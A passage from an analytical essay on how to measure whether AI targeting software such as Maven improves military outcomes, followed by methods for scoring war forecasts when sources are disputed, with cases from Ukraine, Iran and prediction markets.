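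The software alone would score 80. The trusting team gets only two more decisions right than the software, because it accepts 14 of the 20 errors. The sceptical team catches nearly every error but rejects so much good advice that it does worse than the software. To know whether the software helped either team, the instructors would also need to test the officers without it. If the sceptics scored 70 unaided, the software helped them gain four points even though they distrusted it.

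The test should run at the pace of a real campaign. Army leaders hope units using Maven will make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. A staff that catches most errors when it has ten minutes per decision may catch very few in 72 seconds. Defense One (2026) has warned that the push for faster AI threatens to overwhelm planners' ability to validate data.

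### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is Probasco's report that the XVIII Airborne Corps used it to match, with roughly 20 people, the performance of a US targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff. That cell handled targets that forces had to strike quickly during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and many people consider it the most efficient in American military history.

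The corps did so in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The paper mainly covers how the military built the software, and it does not specify which performance measure the two cells shared.

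The two cells differed in several ways besides AI. The 2003 cell worked in a war against people who hid and shot back. Satellites, networks and digital maps also improved greatly over the next two decades, and some of the saving would have come from those alone. The count of 20 leaves out the developers at 21 or more companies, while the count of 2,000 may include people who also did other work. According to a Georgia Tech article, AI in war depends on extensive infrastructure and skilled personnel, most of whom a count of the people in one room would miss.

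Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat the claim that 20 people in 2022 did work that had required 2,000. Their source is Probasco's earlier paper, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. They also report that the first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. According to Baptist News Global's *AI goes to war and schoolchildren are dead*, the 2003 cell took 45 minutes to work through the process, and Maven's first test took more than 12 hours. The article dates Maven's success to four years and ten iterations later, which does not fit the 2022 date. Whichever date is right, an evaluator who tested the tool only once, at the start, would have found it about 16 times slower than the old method. The later gain came from both better software and soldiers' practice with it, and the published accounts do not separate the two effects.

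If the claim is right that a cell using the tool can match the old one with 1 percent of the people, the tool saves labour but does not necessarily help the cell strike better targets.

### Does faster staff work change what a command does?

*Beyond Targeting* addresses this question with two case studies of tools that do not exist yet. One would plan ammunition supply for artillery units. Maven has made targeting so much faster that the guns may run out of shells before they can strike the extra targets.

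The other would help plan air strikes. American staffs work to a 72-hour cycle, so an aircraft normally strikes a planned target three or four days after the commander issues guidance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to cut one stage, matching aircraft to missions, from 12–18 hours to perhaps a few. If "a few" means three, this would save 9 to 15 hours. The saving is an untested forecast, and the figure for the current duration comes from a 2005 dissertation. They think the main obstacle is data. Software cannot assign a pilot to a mission if only the pilot's squadron knows which weapons he is qualified to use.

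Approval rules can also be the bottleneck. David Deptula, a retired general who helped run the air war in Afghanistan in 2001, said the commander of CENTCOM had to approve every bomb in the early stages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Software that found targets faster would only have lengthened the queue. Deptula hopes AI will give commanders better evidence about nearby civilians, and that could have shortened the wait.

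In the Second World War, British controllers used a decision aid, a simple rule called the Tizzy angle, to direct fighters towards German bombers. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) reports that it raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when controllers knew the bombers' altitude, and saved several minutes each time. Interceptions are a better measure than minutes saved because they are closer to what a commander wants, and a fighter that takes off sooner may still miss.

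### Introducing the tool in stages

An army can rarely give new software to every unit on the same day. If it chooses the order at random, the units still waiting become a comparison group with almost no extra effort or expense. Evaluators call this staggered introduction.

In an invented example, six brigades are fighting in similar terrain, and three of them get the tool in April. The evaluator records the share of strikes whose target is still out of action a week later.

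| | January to March | April to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three brigades that got the tool | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Three brigades that did not | 45% | 53% | +8 points |

Comparing the first group with its own past would attribute all 15 points of its improvement to the tool. But the other brigades improved by eight points without it, perhaps because the skies cleared or the enemy ran short of spare parts. Comparing the two groups only after April would give an estimate of two points, without accounting for the first group's lower starting point. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the other brigades' improvement from the first group's, 15 − 8, which gives an estimate of seven points for the tool.

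This comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption fails if the army gives the software first to the brigades with the hardest fighting or the most eager commanders. Choosing the brigades by lot helps avoid this problem. Evaluators can also check whether the two groups followed parallel trends in the months before April.

Chance could also account for the seven points. If each group carried out 200 strikes in each period, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so the tool might have had no effect. With 2,000 instead of 200, the margin would be about four points. The real margin would be wider, because strikes by the same brigade share a commander, weather and an enemy. Strikes by only six brigades therefore provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated strikes would.

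Success rates can also be misleading when the tool changes how many targets a unit attacks. If a brigade goes from 100 strikes a week with a 40 percent success rate to 150 with a 36 percent rate, its success rate falls, but it disables 54 targets a week instead of 40. The evaluator should report both the success rate and the number of targets disabled, along with civilian harm per strike and in total.

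Units that received the tool early make a poor comparison group for later ones. If the early units are still improving with practice, as the Scarlet Dragon soldiers did, their progress makes the tool's effect on the later units look smaller. Evaluators should compare each new group only with units that do not have the tool yet.

It is mostly too late to test Maven this way. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences, and according to Air Force Times, a Pentagon memo in March pushed all the services to adopt it by September. Historians could still compare commands by when they started using it, but CENTCOM and Africa Command differ in many ways besides their software. The method would work better for new versions and add-ons, which the Pentagon could release to randomly chosen units first.

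### When nearly every strike uses the tool

If Maven supported almost every strike in Iran, there are few strikes without it to compare, and those few were probably unusual. In wars where use is more mixed, evaluators can match similar strikes made with and without the tool, as researchers could for Somalia if they had the records. They would also have to match the type of target, because differences between a strike on a factory and one on a mobile launcher would reflect the targets more than the software. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the White House's target categories, which include more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

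A command that uses the tool everywhere could still run a test by briefly hiding its advice. For one target in ten, chosen at random, the officer would record a decision before seeing the tool's recommendation and could revise that decision afterward. The initial decisions would show what the staff would have done without the tool, and nobody would lose access to it. Warnings to aircrew should be exempt, because even a short delay could kill someone.

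Evaluators can also compare sites just above and just below a score cutoff, as Dell and Querubin did with hamlet grades in Vietnam. Suppose officers see only sites that the tool scores 70 or higher. In a hypothetical study of 4,000 sites on each side of the cutoff, forces strike 50 percent of those just above it and 10 percent of those just below. The next month, the enemy fires from 18 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second. Dividing the four-point difference in enemy fire by the 40-point difference in strikes shows that a strike lowers the chance of fire from a site by about ten percentage points, give or take four.

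As in Vietnam, the result applies only to sites that score close to the cutoff, and it depends on staff being unable to move a site across that cutoff. The military would also have to keep the exact scores of sites that no officer saw.

### Auditing strikes and rejected targets

Most investigations begin when someone complains or a journalist visits, so they cover the strikes that people happened to hear about. A random audit would avoid this. Suppose that in one month officers approve 1,500 of the software's proposals. Auditors pick 150 of those targets at random and find that nine were not what the staff believed. That is 6 percent of the sample, which would mean about 90 of all 1,500, though the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 165.

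They should also check 100 of the rejected proposals. If 30 were real targets, officers rejected about 150 real targets that month. Without this check, a command could reduce its known errors by rejecting almost everything and never learn how many real targets it had turned down. The Israeli staff who reportedly checked several hundred names on the Lavender list looked only at people the software had marked, so they could not have found militants it had missed.

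Auditors need better evidence than the staff had, such as later photographs, prisoners' accounts or a visit to the site. The auditors should not know whether a person or a program proposed the target. The work is manageable, since a yearly sample of 300 cases would occupy about three people if each case took two days.

### The records to keep

None of these methods works unless the military saves a few facts about each proposal when it happens.

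| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Version of the tool, and when staff used it | Linking errors to a particular update |
| Recommendation and exact score, including those below the threshold | Comparing cases on either side of the line |
| Whether software or a person first found the target | Telling new strikes from strikes that would have happened anyway |
| Human decision, who made it and how long it took | Measuring over-trust and under-trust |
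| Reason for the decision | Learning which warnings officers noticed or ignored |
| Later damage, with the date and type of evidence | Judging whether the strike worked |
| Civilian harm, including local reports that the military rejects | Comparing harm with and without the tool |

Some of this information would be easy to collect. Probasco notes that Maven can store battle damage assessments, and another Palantir application asks users to confirm or reject the civilians its AI has detected, so the software could log each answer. Officers' reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation are the hardest to collect honestly. Officers in a hurry will type "as recommended", and if superiors judge them by how often they agree with the software, they will agree more often.

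Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. When it asked about a strike on 2 February 2024 after which Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died, a CENTCOM spokesperson answered that there was "no indication that AI was used". A log of how each target was chosen would have allowed a definite answer. It would also help test the argument in Lawfare that the strike on the school at Minab resulted from a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. If the argument is right, targets that people found by hand should have an error rate similar to that of targets found with AI.

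Larry Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decided. He argued that a military cannot know whether its tools make things better or worse unless it assesses effects. He is right that checking is necessary, but the checks also need one of the comparisons above. Finding that 5 percent of strikes harmed civilians does not show whether the figure would have been 3 or 8 percent without the software.

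Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski showed that such records are useful in CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, which draws on several thousand real incidents to describe how civilian harm happens. But the Pentagon has been dismantling its capacity to collect more. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of harm records, while developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. CENTCOM's casualty assessment team went from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times. Zahn (2026) reports in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military has still not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

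### Secrecy, adaptation and too few wars

Military officials can reasonably object that publishing such records would help the enemy. A list of the conditions in which Maven fails to recognise a tank, for example, would show how to hide one. Auditors with security clearances could use the records without publishing them, as GAO did with the F-117 data after the Gulf War. They could release the difference in results between units with and without the tool while withholding its accuracy. To stop officials from releasing only flattering results, the auditors should announce beforehand what they will measure and when they will report. An article in Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigators with binding access, modelled on international aviation rules. Congress could also demand answers, and *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what to ask about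 AI targeting and civilian protection.

Enemies adapt, so a tool can become less effective after it is tested. Grossman and Goldman note that an adversary can attack every step of a machine-learning system, from the data to the finished model. A tool that found 80 percent of launchers in March may find 40 percent in June, after crews have learned to park them in barns. Continuous audits that report results by month and tool version would reveal the decline. Adaptation also makes comparisons between units less reliable. If crews hide from everyone because one brigade has good software, the brigades without it find fewer targets too, and the tool appears to have helped more than it did. If hiding also stops the crews from firing, the comparison misses a benefit to every brigade. Evaluators should therefore count enemy fire across the whole front as well as targets found.

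The hardest problem is the shortage of independent campaigns, because a war aim usually succeeds or fails only once. Suppose there were twelve similar campaigns, six with the tool and six without. All six with the tool succeed, as do three of the six without it. If the tool made no difference and nine of the twelve campaigns were going to succeed anyway, all six that used it would still succeed by chance about one time in eleven. Twelve campaigns would also take decades, and by then the software would be very different.

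Evaluators can learn more by estimating separately how the tool changes the number of targets disabled and how disabling those targets affects the campaign's aim. If staggered introduction shows that the tool disables 20 more launch sites a month, and a threshold study shows that disabling ten sites prevents one attack on shipping, the tool prevents about two attacks a month. If crews move to spare launchers, it prevents none. If the extra strikes resemble the marginal bombing that Dell and Querubin studied in Vietnam, which strengthened the Viet Cong, even a very accurate tool could set the campaign back by making more strikes possible.

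Some aims have parts that evaluators can observe every day or in every district. They can count the ships passing through a strait each day, or the taxes collected in each village, and compare places and weeks in which the tool led to more strikes with those in which it did not. An aim such as making a government accept peace terms has no such parts. Evaluators can still measure the tool's effect on strikes, but they must use other evidence, such as archives and participants' accounts, to judge whether the strikes affected the government's decision.

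## How to forecast a war when the data are disputed

Unlike an evaluator, who looks back at a campaign, a forecaster has to commit to a probability before anyone knows how it will end. Someone later scores that probability against a published account of what happened. In a war, people often dispute that account, so a forecaster has to consider how events will be reported as well as the events themselves.

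### From a claim to a question

Nobody can score the statement "the campaign is working", because whoever made it can decide afterwards what it meant. To turn it into a forecasting question, the writer has to add a date, a threshold and a resolution source, which is the publication or authority used to decide the outcome.

The American strikes on Iran in July 2026 show how much a forecast depends on the wording of the question. Their stated aim was to reduce Iran's ability to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Here are two invented questions that someone could have written in mid-July.

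| | Question about targets | Question about the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Will US forces strike at least 1,000 targets in Iran in July? | Will an average of at least 40 commercial ships a day pass through the strait in the last week of September? |
| Resolution source | CENTCOM's press releases | Kpler's ship-tracking data |
| Who can bring about a yes | CENTCOM | Iran, shipowners, insurers and the US Navy, among others |
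| Weakness of the source | The same command strikes the targets and counts them | Kpler may miss ships that switch off their tracking signals |

The number of targets struck is fairly easy to forecast. CENTCOM had reported more than 300 targets in three nights, so at that pace it would reach 1,000 in about ten. But we would learn little about shipping from a correct forecast. After nearly two weeks of bombing, only a handful of ships a day were getting through.

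One published question, "Iran agrees to end enrichment of uranium by June 30?", came close to a stated aim of the war. On 18 June 2026 the crowd forecast was 67 percent and the forecast from an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was 18 percent, according to LLM Predict's *Round zTexbb0r* (2026), a page on a hobby site that records AI forecasts. The model's output gave two reasons: the memorandum signed the day before only promised more talks, and Iran had never agreed to stop all enrichment. Even a yes would not have shown that the aim was met, because a country can agree to stop enriching uranium and then continue. The resolution source also matters. Trump had said in March that Iran accepted this condition, so a question that relied on his word could have resolved yes three months earlier.

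Careful writers try to close gaps in a question's rules. Good Judgment Open's *When will Israel publicly announce that a ceasefire covering the whole of* (2025) excluded conditional announcements and defined Iran as its territory, airspace and territorial waters. But a precisely worded question can differ from the one people want answered. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reproduces a question on whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July 2025. Its rules excluded intercepted missiles, so if Iran had fired fifty missiles at Israel and Israel had shot them all down, the ceasefire would have held under those rules.

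On Metaculus, a site where people publish probabilities without having to bet money, 490 people forecast *Will the US and Iran agree to a ceasefire before May 2026?* (2026), which resolved yes. The ceasefire was real, but *The Iran War at Six Months* (Cook, Hoffman and Ewers, 2026) notes that the two sides later traded strikes.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it does not (0.8²). Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. On the enrichment question, the crowd would score 0.45 and DeepSeek 0.03 if the answer was no; if it was yes, the crowd would score 0.11 and DeepSeek 0.67.

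*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) distinguishes accuracy, which the Brier score measures, from calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect to score 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen. This holds only if she is scored on the outcome she was forecasting.

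### When the source is wrong one time in ten

Suppose a contest has many questions about whether Russia will hold a certain village on a certain Friday, and the chance is always 95 percent. A map settles the questions, and it is wrong one time in ten, at random and in both directions. It will show Russian control 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The table compares someone who forecasts whether Russia will hold the village with someone who forecasts what the map will show.

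| | Forecast | Average score against the map | Average score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the village | 95% | 0.129 | 0.048 |
| Forecasts the map | 86% | 0.120 | 0.056 |

The person who forecasts the map wins the contest, although the other forecaster has the better picture of the war. The gap is small because the map's errors are random, but it grows if the source leans one way. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a strait will be safe by June, but a navy spokesman settles the question. The spokesman would always announce that the strait was safe if it was, and would do so half the time if it was not. The chance of a yes is then 60 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), so the forecaster should say 60 percent even though he thinks the strait will probably not be safe.

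*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often real sources are wrong. It covers 208 geopolitical events from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Fan, Sun and Zhao dated each event by the first news report that met the contract's rules, and their dates gave the same answers as Polymarket's official resolutions 98 percent of the time. But they left out questions that depended on maps or statements, and events they could not date. Sources are probably wrong much more often about disputed territory.

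### Bettors and the record

Polymarket took bets on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad in eastern Ukraine by the end of 15 November 2025. Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15* reproduces the rule, which counted Russia as having taken the town's station if any part of a certain intersection was red on the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) map. Someone at ISW turned the intersection red that day and the bet paid out, but the red was gone by the next morning.

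Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that bettors had put $1.3 million into a market on the fighting for a Ukrainian town, and that a few stood to profit by up to 33,000 percent. A profit that large means they had bought at about a third of a cent per $1 share, when the market put the chance of a yes at about 0.3 percent. A forecaster who gave the same probability would have had a Brier score of 0.99, almost the worst possible, even though Ukraine was still fighting for the town days later.

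ISW (2025) called the edit unauthorised and apologised, without mentioning betting. The next day it took a researcher's name off its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that he had been fired, but ISW did not confirm this. The timing is also unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the false advance to before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while ISW dates the edit to the following night, US time. ISW's timing fits the midnight deadline better.

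ISW objects to people using its maps to settle bets. It now marks the map while staff are editing it and again when the day's version is final. Bettors had already complained about another ISW map, which showed Russia holding a railway in Kupiansk on 29 October when two rival maps did not. A question writer could at least specify the day's final version, allow two days for corrections, and require a second map to show the same result.

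*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (Fabian, 2026) describes how bettors threatened a reporter in March 2026 over his account of a missile strike. On 10 March an Iranian missile exploded in a forest outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that it had hit an open area. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile would not count. Those who had bet "no" needed the explosion to have come from the falling debris of an intercepted missile.

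They began with polite emails asking for a correction. Then someone circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. Another journalist's acquaintance offered him a share of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian to change the story. Finally, a man who said he stood to lose $900,000 threatened Fabian's life and described his family. Fabian was frightened enough to consider revising the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but he left it unchanged and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the accounts.

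Fabian's report was accurate, as far as he knew from the army and video of the blast. The case is worrying mainly because another reporter might have given in, and readers would have seen what looked like an ordinary correction. A forecaster has less reason to assume that a source's errors are random when more money depends on what it reports.

### How forecasters did on Ukraine and Iran

Metaculus forecasters did well at predicting whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists their combined forecasts, and the Brier scores in the table are calculated from them.

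| Date | Probability of invasion in 2022 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | 0.23 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |

Other sites were slower. Manifold, which uses play money, stood at 36 percent on 14 February, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), a blog post from the first days of the war. Insight Prediction, which uses real money, was at only 78 percent on the eve of the invasion, according to the same blog's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022). The sites' questions differed in wording and end date, so the comparison is rough.

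Forecasters then misjudged the war itself. On Metaculus, the forecast chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April reached 90 percent on the first day and was 69 percent a few days later. Kyiv did not fall, so those forecasts scored 0.81 and 0.48. On Polymarket, the chance that Zelensky would still be president on 22 April fell as low as 12 percent. According to the blog, several commentators also got one question right and the other wrong. Two who had expected the invasion also expected Ukraine to collapse, while the strategist Edward Luttwak thought Ukraine would be hard to conquer and concluded that Putin would not try. Predicting what a government will do and predicting how its army will perform seem to be different skills.

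The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Iran be at war with another country in the next year?* had 140 forecasters, whose final forecast was 29 percent. The war of June 2025 resolved the question as yes, giving the forecast a score of 0.50. One miss doesn't show that the forecasters were bad at forecasting, since events with a 29 percent chance happen fairly often.

The Polymarket study is more informative because it covers so many events. A day before the news broke, prices were at 50 percent or higher for only 56 percent of the geopolitical events that happened, but for all 51 of the central-bank decisions that Fan and colleagues used as a comparison. The median price a day ahead was 97 percent for talks and meetings but only 32 percent for military strikes.

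Polymarket reported in 2025 that its markets were 90.4 percent accurate a month ahead. But 74 percent of its yes-or-no markets resolve no, so someone who always answered no would be right about three-quarters of the time without ever warning anyone. A better test of a warning is recall, the share of events that happened for which prices were high beforehand.

Much of the difficulty is in predicting when a war will start. A week before the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, traders put the chance of an attack at 20 percent by the end of that month, 63 percent by the end of March, and 75 percent by the end of the year. The day before the attack, the price of the February contract implied only a 7 percent chance. Six weeks earlier, the January contract had reached 78 percent, but no attack came that month. Only about an eighth of the information in prices was about when events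 would happen.

Readers can get more accurate warnings by combining the contracts for all the deadlines. When Fan and colleagues did this, 45 percent of the warnings of an event within seven days were right, compared with 24 percent for warnings from a single contract. But the combined method raised far fewer alarms and caught only 19 percent of the events instead of 44 percent.

### Where AI forecasters stand

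AI systems were far behind the best human forecasters in 2025 but had nearly caught up by summer 2026. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

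The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a rival test called ForecastBench, found in July that the best models probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*, partly because an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever prices move, even if the news doesn't justify it. That could matter in war, because an AI that followed Polymarket would have the same trouble with dates. The company also pointed to the large lead of Metaculus's professionals, but by then that lead had almost disappeared.

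*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots stood first, fourth and fifth on 20 August in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished in the top two places, and no AI had won the contest before.

These results are weaker evidence about forecasting war than they seem, because companies and regulators publish clear answers to the tournament's typical questions. Metaculus (2026) gives examples from the spring tournament, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares.

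Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested AI models on the Iran war. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave five models only the news published before each moment, and asked 42 questions about what would follow. All the models had finished training before the war. Their average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and a model that always said 50 percent would get 0.50. The models did better on energy and shipping (0.79) than on political signals or the spread of the war to other countries (both 0.67).

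The scoring method rewards overconfident forecasts because it uses the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap. A model that estimates a 70 percent chance scores best, on average, by reporting 100 percent. The study also had to count any event that had not happened by mid-March as a no. Li and colleagues warn that for some questions the right answer was "not yet". The ceasefire, for example, came in early April.

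### Raven Sentry and the warning problem

A forecast of an attack can also change what happens. In 2019 American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began developing Raven Sentry, an AI system that predicted insurgent attacks. They trained it on records of past attacks and gave it open sources such as weather data, news reports and commercial satellite images. Colonel Thomas Spahr wrote in 2024 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, that the system had reached 70 percent accuracy by October 2020, meaning that when it gave an attack its highest probability, an attack followed about 70 percent of the time.

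The system's accuracy is the share of its strong warnings that came true. It helps a commander decide whether to act on a warning, but it does not include attacks that came without one. If the system gave 40 strong warnings in a season and 28 came true, its accuracy would be 70 percent whether insurgents attacked 35 times that season or 280 times.

The accuracy figure also depends on what commanders did with the warnings. Suppose the system gives 100 warnings, and 80 attacks would follow if nobody reacted. The commander sends reinforcements every time, and half the attackers see them and give up. Only 40 attacks take place, so the system looks 40 percent accurate instead of 80. If the reinforcements worked better, it would look even less accurate. The figure can also be too high if extra patrols run into insurgents who were not planning an attack and the staff record the firefight as a correct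 prediction.

To correct for this, the staff have to record how they responded to each warning. Scoring only the warnings they ignored could underestimate the system's accuracy, because they probably ignored the least convincing ones. A commander with enough troops to answer only half the warnings could choose which half by lottery. In the example, attacks would follow about 40 of the 50 unanswered warnings and 20 of the 50 answered ones. The staff would learn that the warnings were right 80 percent of the time and that reinforcements halved the attacks. Without a lottery, the staff can look for traces of cancelled attacks, such as hidden weapons or prisoners' accounts.

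### Working rules

Sources that copy each other should count as one. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then reads a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true. She should raise her estimate to 75 percent. Ten such independent reports would justify near certainty, but ten articles repeating the same report would still justify only 75 percent. One of Fabian's correspondents complained that an Indian news site was already quoting Fabian's story about Beit Shemesh, which made one report look like two. AI forecasters can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues kept syndicated articles as separate items in the news they gave their models, to imitate what a real forecaster would see.

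Forecasts of disputed quantities should be ranges, because a single number hides the uncertainty. In November, US intelligence agencies gave a range for Iran's ballistic missiles and had little confidence in it. A forecaster should give one range for the next published estimate and a wider one for the true number. She should also specify what counts, since Ukraine's figures for Russian losses have variously covered the killed, the severely wounded and all the wounded. If she gives 50 ranges that she thinks are each 80 percent likely to contain the answer, about 40 should contain it. If only 25 do, she is overconfident.

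Conditional questions help when the outcome depends on a decision. Someone could ask forecasters whether 40 ships a day will pass through the Strait of Hormuz in April if the United States resumes bombing before February, and whether 40 a day will pass if it does not. Only the question whose condition comes true is scored. Answers of 20 percent and 45 percent would not show that bombing keeps ships away, because a president is more likely to resume bombing if talks have collapsed, and shipowners would then avoid the strait even without bombing.

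Finally, forecasts are worth scoring twice, once by the agreed source at the deadline and again when better records become available. By July 1968, for example, MACV had raised its January count of North Vietnamese troops in the South by about two-thirds. A forecaster who had predicted the higher figure would have scored badly against the original count and well against the revised one.
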